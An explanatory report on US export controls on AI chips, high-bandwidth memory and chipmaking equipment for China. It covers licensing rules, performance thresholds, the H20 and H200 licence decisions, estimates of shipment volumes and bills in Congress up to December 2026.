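# US controls on AI hardware for China: from GPUs to memory, packaging, foundries and smuggling networks

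## What goes into an AI data centre, and how does US export law reach it?

US export controls on AI hardware are licensing rules that limit sales of chips, chipmaking machines and related technology to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of them on 7 October 2022. They covered AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and some of the machines that make advanced chips. BIS has since extended the rules to high-bandwidth memory, to orders that chip designers place with foreign factories, to the firms that package chips and, in November 2026, to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rules also bind foreign firms, because advanced chip factories almost everywhere depend on American tools.

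Washington's stated reasons for the October 2022 chip controls were mainly military. When it revised the rule a year later, BIS (2023) restated its aim of keeping the chips out of work on weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It argued that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of those weapons, and that Beijing wanted the models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS also cited competition, pointing to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind its rules, in which Congress treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a requirement of national security. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* adds the aim of thwarting "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting commercial advances to military use.

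Beijing rejects this account. Its officials say that Washington stretches national security to cover ordinary trade and that the real aim is to contain China's development. In December 2022, China took a complaint to the World Trade Organization. American analysts' descriptions of the policy lend the objection some support. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists choking off China's access to the future of AI and preventing it from making its own alternatives among the policy's rationales. A rule that keeps the fastest chips from every buyer in a country will slow its hospitals and software firms as well as its army. But another rationale CSIS lists, letting American firms keep selling China less advanced technology to protect their revenue, fits poorly with general containment.

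### From a design to a working data centre

A few companies dominate each step in making and using an accelerator, and most of them are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands.

| Step | Leading firms and home countries |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD (US); Huawei (China) |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens (Germany) |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands); Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
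| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US); SMIC (China) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) |
| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom (US) |
| Data centre operation | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta (US); Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance (China) |

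Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known AI accelerators. Its engineers lay out and test the circuits in design software, because a chip has billions of transistors, too many to place by hand. Nvidia has no chip factory and relies heavily on TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips designed by others. Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, counts this reliance among the main risks to Nvidia. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into dies, the single pieces of silicon that do the computing.

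An AI processor needs fast memory because, as CSIS explains, it otherwise sits idle while it waits for data. Designers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of vertically stacked memory dies, right beside the processor. Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, put HBM at roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one densely connected unit. CSIS describes an accelerator joined to HBM by CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, as the basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips.

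The packaged chip goes onto a board and the board into a server, usually at a Taiwanese assembler. One of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, according to Nvidia, connects 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in a liquid-cooled design. The assemblers are mostly a stop on the way. In Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, the company estimated that 76% of its data centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan belonged to end customers in the United States and Europe. (The same detour makes it hard to tell from sales figures alone where chips end up.)

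The last of the electronics is the networking that connects the accelerators. Training a large model splits the work across thousands of them, and they must constantly exchange results. Nvidia sells networking equipment as well as chips, and The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reports $215.9 Billion in FY 2026 Revenue* says the company's data centre networking revenue grew 142%. The operator also needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

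A shortage at any one of these steps limits the output of the whole chain. Suppose each accelerator needs two processor dies, eight memory stacks and one slot on a packaging line, and suppliers deliver 200,000 working dies, 480,000 stacks and 80,000 slots in a year. That is enough dies for 100,000 accelerators and enough packaging for 80,000, but only enough memory for 60,000, and a new foundry line would not raise that limit. Yield, the share of manufactured units that work, lowers output further. Failures late in the chain waste the most parts, since one packaging fault can ruin two good dies and eight good stacks.

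Money cannot clear a bottleneck quickly either. Nvidia, whose supply chain is still mainly in Asia, tells investors that its expansion into the United States and Latin America depends on how fast local manufacturers can raise production. Washington therefore needs to deny China only one scarce input, provided that China can neither make it nor buy it from someone else. Much of the dispute over the controls is about whether that condition holds.

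People in the industry often call the finished data centre an "AI factory". The term describes the whole site as one production system that takes in electricity and data and produces the answers of AI models, which operators count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, described the building of AI factories in Nvidia (2026) as "the largest infrastructure expansion in human history". It is a seller's term, useful in so far as it draws attention away from the single chip, but export law starts from the individual parts of the data centre.

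### When a sale needs a licence

BIS's rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first determines jurisdiction, meaning whether the EAR apply to the item. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to everything inside the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is now, and certain foreign-made goods. Many goods covered by the EAR can be sold without a licence.

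Next the exporter classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains and in which every entry has a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. High-bandwidth memory has its own paragraph in 3A090. Goods subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Some sales that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a licence exception.

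For accelerators, the most important destinations are the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. BIS also considers who owns the buyer, as well as where the goods are delivered. In CSIS's example, Huawei cannot lawfully avoid the rule on advanced memory by ordering through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

When an export needs a licence, BIS's review policy strongly affects whether the applicant gets one. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Most of the chip "bans" are legally licence requirements with this presumption. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without the presumption and can approve it with conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from the first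 policy to the second. Exports of these chips are still restricted. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe the terms for Nvidia's H200: an applicant must certify that the exports will not materially delay American orders, total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users, and the licensee must document who will use the chips. They doubt that American officials can verify much of this once the chips are in China.

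### Controls on named buyers and on uses

The Entity List names organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. A committee of officials from several US departments decides which organisations to list. The restriction applies whenever a listed organisation takes part in a transaction, whether as purchaser, end user or intermediary, and BIS says that its most common policy for these licence applications is a presumption of denial. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025), some entries cover every item subject to the EAR and others cover only part of the control list, so an exporter has to read the relevant entry.

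For now, a subsidiary that BIS has not listed does not automatically inherit its parent's restrictions, which leaves an obvious gap. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027.

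End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. They apply when the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which in the EAR includes awareness that the use is highly probable. The October 2022 rules applied these controls to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, barring American firms from knowingly supplying them with almost anything. CSIS calls these the strictest controls in the package, though not necessarily the most effective. Industry sources told its researchers that Chinese chipmakers had set up shell companies to deceive American suppliers. BIS has a few hundred staff to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it relies heavily on sellers to catch such deception.

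The newest end-use control took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This applies even if the chips never go near China. A later change of use can also trigger the requirement, even for an owner who had no part in the original export.

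### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

Two rules bring foreign-made goods under the EAR. The first, the de minimis rule, applies when controlled US content exceeds a set percentage of the product's value. For China the limit is usually 25%, and for a few countries under tighter embargo, such as Iran and North Korea, it is 10%. A Japanese machine worth $1 million could therefore be exported to China without triggering this rule if it contained $200,000 of controlled American parts (20%), but not if it contained $300,000 (30%). BIS has set the limit at zero for some chipmaking machines, so a single listed American chip can bring one under the EAR.

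The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American parts, because it depends on how the manufacturer made the product. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate result of using technology or software. The rule covers goods that come directly from certain listed technology or software subject to the EAR. It also covers goods from a foreign plant if the plant, or any equipment essential to production there, including testing equipment, is itself the direct product of listed American technology.

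Suppose a company in Singapore designs a fast accelerator, has TSMC make it in Taiwan, and sells it to a cloud company in Shanghai. No part of the chip is American, and it never enters the United States.

1. The de minimis rule does not catch the chip, since its controlled US content is zero.
2. The foreign direct product rule does. The chip is fast enough to fall under 3A090, and TSMC made it with essential machines that are the product of listed American technology. The version of the rule for advanced computing once applied only to certain destinations and to companies with Chinese or other D:5 parents, but it now applies to any destination in the world, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept that reach.
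3. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR. Its classification and its Chinese destination together mean that the sale needs a licence.
4. BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial or case by case, depending largely on the chip's speed.

If the buyer had been a Japanese company in Japan, with no Chinese parent and no plan to serve Chinese customers, the chip would still have been subject to the EAR at the third step, but the sale would not ordinarily have needed a licence.

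The first Trump administration had already used the same reasoning in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, on the grounds that TSMC's production relied heavily on American equipment. The rule has less force inside China. According to CSIS, American officials do not expect Chinese firms to comply. The rule works on companies such as TSMC because they could lose American suppliers and customers, and they face serious legal and financial risk if BIS catches them breaking it.

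## Which AI chips may be sold to China, and how has the line moved?

BIS decides whether an AI chip needs a licence for China mainly by its technical specifications. Since 2022 it has changed which specifications it considers and their limits. After each of the early changes, Nvidia released a chip just below the new limit. At the end of 2026, an American company could sell the slowest AI chips to most Chinese buyers without a licence. It could apply for a licence to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, but could expect a refusal for anything from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

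### The 2022 test and the A800

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. BIS measured arithmetic speed by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length (the number of binary digits in each number it processed), and set the limit at 4,800. The limit for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), totalled across the chip's connections in both directions.

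Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by 16, and its links carry exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it did the same with the much faster H100, slowing its links from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s and selling it as the H800.

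Both chips were legal, and neither was slower than the original at the arithmetic that AI models mostly use. Their slower links make the chips in a large training run wait longer for one another's results, but engineers can recover much of that time by arranging the work so that less data moves between chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, and the model rivalled leading American ones of the time.

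### How the 2023 formulas work

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer rate and set its limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density instead. BIS presented the new text partly as a simplification, after a commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. The formulas are short:

- TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length
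- Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers count it as two operations in their advertised speeds, so a figure such as the A100's 312 trillion operations per second already includes the formula's factor of 2. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for models in which half the numbers are zero, but the formula uses the ordinary, "dense" speed.

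Multiplying by the bit length puts operations of different bit lengths on one scale. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations or 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and its TPP is 36,000 either way. When the results differ, the chip's TPP is the highest of them.

| Entry in the control list | Limits for data-centre chips |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more |
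| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a performance density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporters need a licence to ship chips in either group to China. BIS also created an exception for the weaker chips in 3A090.b, which lets an exporter ship them if it notifies BIS and BIS does not object. Neither entry covers chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, unless their TPP is 4,800 or more.

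The limit on performance density stops chipmakers from getting around the TPP limit by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia had divided the H100 design into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could combine four of them to match the H100's computing power. But each would measure only about 204 square millimetres, so its performance density would still be 19.4, far above the threshold of 5.92.

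The specifications in the next table are the published ones, except that the B200's die area is approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,000 | Restricted |
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Restricted |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Below them |
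| H200 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Restricted |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22.5 | 8,000 | Restricted |

The A800 and H800 had the same TPP as the chips they were based on, so the new rule stopped their sale. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, whose TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit and whose performance density is just under the limit of 3.2. A chip with a TPP close to 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres of silicon to stay under that density, which is near the largest die that chipmaking machines can print in one exposure. The H20 appears to use the full H100 die with most of its arithmetic units switched off, so it takes as much silicon as an H100 but delivers 15% of the computing speed.

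### Why the H20 was good at running models

Neither formula takes account of memory, and the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read from its memory, often limits how fast a model can write an answer. The model produces one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Nvidia also gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s links, since BIS no longer limited them.

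A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of it to generate each token for a single user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so each read takes 17.5 milliseconds and limits the chip to about 57 tokens a second. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it needs 20.9 milliseconds and is limited to about 48. Computing speed hardly affects these limits, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, which the H20 finishes in about half a millisecond.

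The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the chip at once, because it can read the parameters once for a whole batch of users but must do more arithmetic for each additional user. On these simple assumptions, which leave out the memory that each conversation takes up, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 300 on the H100. Training and reading long prompts also need a lot of arithmetic, and the H20 is poor at both. But models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer became common in 2025, and they spend much of their time generating text, which suits the H20.

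### From the H20 ban to the H200

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. It imposed the requirement by letter, without changing the published limits. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion of the chips (Nvidia, 2025).

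The administration was loosening other controls at the time. In May it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to ration chip sales to much of the world, and in July it promised Nvidia licences for the H20 after all. In August President Trump confirmed that, in exchange, Nvidia and its American rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. Beijing discouraged purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the licences, so a 15% share would have come to about $9 million.

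In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump went much further and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The H200, then one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and more memory bandwidth. This time the government's share would be 25%.

### The rule of January 2026

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It kept the 2023 limits, but officials now review applications to export some chips above those limits to China and Macau case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 easily meets both conditions. AMD's MI325X only just meets the TPP condition, at 1,307 × 16 = 20,912. The B200 fails both conditions.

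The chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. That prevents Nvidia from designing another China-only chip to fit just inside the new limits, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20.

Besides the terms Tang and Tran describe, BIS requires a laboratory to confirm each shipment's specifications before export. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It may test a sample it picks from each batch. The volume cap applies to each product separately, so AMD cannot use Nvidia's American sales to justify larger exports of its own.

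The buyer must also screen remote users of the chips, and the application must list any who are in China or seven other countries, or whose parent company is in one of them. For a Chinese cloud company, that could mean listing nearly all its customers. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

BIS still applies a presumption of denial to some routes, including shipments to China from anywhere outside the United States. An H200 therefore cannot go directly from the factory in Taiwan to Shanghai. It must first be sent to an American laboratory, and its importer owes a 25% tariff when it enters the United States. The tariff lets the government collect its share without taxing an export. The presumption also remains for Chinese companies' sites in third countries. On paper, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a better chance of getting H200s for a data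 centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

### How many H200s could the rule let through?

The rule sets no fixed number, since the cap depends on American sales that Nvidia does not publish. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, worked out an estimate. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the maximum at up to one million chips, in these steps:

1. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025.
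2. IFP assumes that about half of them, roughly 2.1 million, were H200s, because large shipments of that chip began only around the third quarter of 2024.
3. It assumes that 75% of the H200s went to the United States, which gives 1,575,000.
4. Half of that is 787,500.

The same method gives about 29,600 allowed MI325Xs, for a total of roughly 817,000 chips. IFP rounds this up to one million in case actual sales were higher or more of the chips stayed in the United States.

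The least certain figure is the H200's share of sales. A 40% share would put the cap at 645,000 H200s, and a 60% share would put it at about 970,000. Both are far below the more than two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by January 2026. The cap is also unlikely to rise much, because American customers have switched to newer chips. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and had fallen to 23,000 by the last quarter of 2025.

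The certification about American supply could be stricter, because it also covers factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. IFP found only weak evidence that selling those to China would reduce American supply at current prices, but judged that making new ones almost certainly would. TSMC's customers wanted three times as many 3-nanometre wafers as it could make, and the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026. In March 2026, while waiting for Beijing to approve imports, Nvidia reportedly moved H200 production capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin. By then it had made about 250,000 new H200s, which an applicant could hardly have certified honestly if IFP is right.

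### How many have arrived?

The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US allowance is understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Ten full allowances would total one million chips, the same as IFP's ceiling. The government has not published a total.

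Deliveries were far smaller and came late. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who runs BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November several large internet companies had about that many.

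On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China and had included none in its forecast. She said it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She did not say why shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent.

The sales figure is the best available check on the number of chips. IFP cites a reported price of $27,000 per chip for Chinese buyers, so $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. That total fits reasonably well with a handful of companies receiving 10,000 each and some smaller deliveries, and is less than a tenth of what the licences may have allowed.

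One report is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's announced sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) recounts that two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times the announced sales. US export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a legal stockpile there would also have needed American licences. It would have had to build up after Kessler's testimony, in under four months. Nvidia may still own most of the chips and not have counted them as sales, or the sources may be wrong about the number. The sales figure is the safer guide to what Chinese companies have received.

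Chinese companies are also buying chips below the export limits again. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, less powerful Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules. At list prices the cards would cost over $35 billion, almost fifteen times the quarter's licensed Hopper sales. The orders may not become sales, and Beijing could obstruct these cards as well. But if Nvidia delivers them, they will account for far more of its legal Chinese business than the H200s that Washington and Beijing spent a year negotiating over.

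### Should the United States sell?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made the best-known case for selling. He has long argued that controls encourage Chinese companies to develop alternatives and shut American firms out of the market (Fortune, 2025). Software also supports his case, because developers write most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to Huawei's chips takes work. A Chinese company that can keep buying Nvidia chips has little reason to switch. Supporters add that the revenue pays for American research. Kress told investors in 2025 that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy.

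The revenue is small by Nvidia's standards. In one quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. While factories are full, a new H200 for China also takes the place of a chip that Nvidia could have sold elsewhere, probably for more. The revenue argument is much stronger for the old stock. The 700,000 H200s left over in 2025 were worth about $19 billion at $27,000 each, and few other customers wanted them.

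Dependence is harder to judge. Chinese companies plainly want Nvidia's products. By the end of October, the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. But the Chinese government can decide how dependent they become. In July, officials told companies that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters. Beijing would then get American chips for the work that Chinese ones do worst while keeping a large market for Huawei and its rivals, which is nearly the opposite of what Huang argues would happen.

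Opponents mainly object that the sales give China computing power it could not otherwise get. IFP calculates that one million chips would provide about four times as much computing power as the chips China's own factories could make in 2026, and that the two million H200s on order in January would roughly match OpenAI's computing power.

IFP also argues that making a new H200 for China takes more computing power from the United States than it gives China. The H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Those B200s could do 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the H200s, by the TPP figures above. IFP acknowledges that this is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory makers cannot raise output at all. The argument also doesn't apply to chips that already exist. For that leftover stock,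 the question is whether about $19 billion in sales is worth a large increase in Chinese computing power, and anyone who supports the controls should probably say no.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has been trying to take some of this decision away from the president. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but negotiators left it out of the defence bill for fiscal 2026. Its main successor is the AI OVERWATCH Act. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered in January 2026 would have let Congress review and block chip exports, much as it can with arms sales.

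Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act again turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the measure into the Senate version, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. Two related bills went in with it: the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips after export, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking machines. Beijing called US chip curbs a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

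Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the package, and he did so on 3 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the version Scott accepted would bar sales of chips on a par with Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already applies a presumption of denial to such chips, so the ban would change little at first, but the president could no longer lift the restriction on his own, as Trump did for the H200. The H200, which is a generation older, would apparently stay under case-by-case review.

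By 8 December the House's defence bill contained all three measures, though none was yet law. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, said Congress was on track to pass them within days.

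## What do the controls on chipmaking machines stop Chinese factories from making?

Limits on the sale of AI chips would achieve little if Chinese foundries could make equivalent chips themselves, so the United States, the Netherlands and Japan also restrict sales of the machines that chip factories need. These controls make advanced chips slow and expensive for China to produce, especially the large dies in AI accelerators, but they have not stopped production. SMIC, China's largest foundry, reached roughly TSMC's 2018 technology by 2023 and has since moved part of the way to TSMC's 2020 technology.

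### Printing lines finer than the light allows

A chip factory builds circuits by repeating three steps. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine then projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it bare. An advanced chip takes dozens of these cycles.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern the factory can print in one exposure. In theory, the closest spacing at which a machine can repeat a line is half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics can focus. The two kinds of machine at issue differ greatly:

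- Deep ultraviolet (DUV), in its best form, with water between lens and wafer ("immersion"): 0.5 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 71.5 nanometres
- Extreme ultraviolet (EUV): 0.5 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 20.5 nanometres

The finest wires on a 7-nanometre chip repeat about every 40 nanometres. (The "7" is a trade name for a generation of technology, not a measurement.) An EUV machine, unlike a DUV machine, can print those wires in one exposure.

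A factory without EUV has to use multiple patterning, which builds up one layer's pattern in several rounds. It can print every second line, etch, and then print the lines in between. Or it can print a set of lines, deposit a film on both sides of each one, and etch away the originals, leaving two thin walls in place of each line. Repeating the deposition and etching produces four walls for each original line. The factory then needs further exposures to cut the lines to length. Deposition and etching machines do much of this extra work, so the controls cover them as well as lithography machines.

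The most obvious drawback of multiple patterning is that it is slow. A DUV machine that exposes 280 wafers an hour can finish only 70 an hour if a layer needs four exposures, so the factory needs four times as many machines for that layer, plus more deposition and etching. Alignment is harder to fix by spending more. Each exposure has to line up precisely with the existing pattern, and if the gaps between wires are 20 nanometres wide, a 3-nanometre error takes up 15% of the gap. Larger errors cause short circuits or broken connections. Intel relied heavily on multiple patterning for its 10-nanometre chips, which are comparable to TSMC's 7-nanometre ones. It planned them for 2016 but didn't reach volume production until 2019. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV alone in 2018, but it adopted EUV soon afterwards.

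Extra steps also leave more defects, which ruin large dies far more often than small ones. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose a factory with EUV leaves 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre and one that relies on multiple patterning leaves 0.3. These rates are only illustrative, but they show the effect on a standard 300-millimetre wafer:

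| Die | Dies per wafer | Working dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | Working dies at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 100 mm² | 640 | 579 (90%) | 474 (74%) |
| AI accelerator, 800 mm² | 64 | 29 (45%) | 6 (9%) |

The phone company loses 18% of its output and the accelerator company loses 80%. Real designers lose less because they build in spare circuits and sell partly faulty dies as slower products. Even so, a factory that can make a good phone chip may be far from making AI chips in quantity.

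### From one machine to whole factories

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew ASML's export licence when it expired the next year.

In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing its links to the Chinese military. But it applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below, and reviewed other items case by case. Few machines other than EUV are unique to such chips, so SMIC could keep buying most of what it needed.

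The October 2022 rule dealt with factories according to what they could make. It restricted supplies to any Chinese factory producing one of three things:

- processors and other logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below
- flash memory with 128 layers or more

BIS also began requiring American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the making of such chips in China, even if no American product was involved. American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of Chinese factories within days. BIS reasoned, and restated in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), that China could obtain the chips it cannot import by making them at home.

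The rules for machines have had two tiers since then, as CSIS explains. Equipment useful only for advanced chips needs a licence to be shipped anywhere in China. A much longer list of equipment, useful for both old and new chips, needs one only for certain factories and buyers. This lets American companies keep selling to ordinary Chinese factories, but the system depends on sellers knowing what a factory actually makes.

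If only the US had imposed controls, ASML and Tokyo Electron would have taken the sales that American firms lost. After months of negotiation, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better immersion machines that September. The Dutch rule covers machines that can align one layer with another to within 1.5 nanometres, which includes ASML's NXT:2000i and everything newer. In October 2023 BIS used its zero de minimis limit to control exports of two slightly older ASML models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch took over the licensing of those models a year later.

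The last big revision came in December 2024 and also restricted high-bandwidth memory. BIS added new categories of equipment and said many of them were meant to make multiple patterning harder. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers, and extended the foreign direct product rule to machines simply because they contain a chip made with American equipment. Since nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, CSIS thought the rule could conceivably cover all the world's chipmaking equipment. The extended rule ended American toolmakers' practice of moving production to places such as Malaysia and shipping to China from there.

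BIS exempted 33 countries from some of these requirements, including Japan and most of the European Union. Under the new rule, a Dutch company's exports from the Netherlands stay under Dutch control as long as the Dutch rules are equivalent, but its exports from a country such as Singapore fall under American control. South Korea, Taiwan and Israel did not get the exemption. Suppliers had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the equipment provisions, which gave Chinese buyers a few more weeks to take deliveries. BIS has not substantially changed the equipment rules since, according to ChinaTalk's 2026 newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

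### What SMIC has made without EUV

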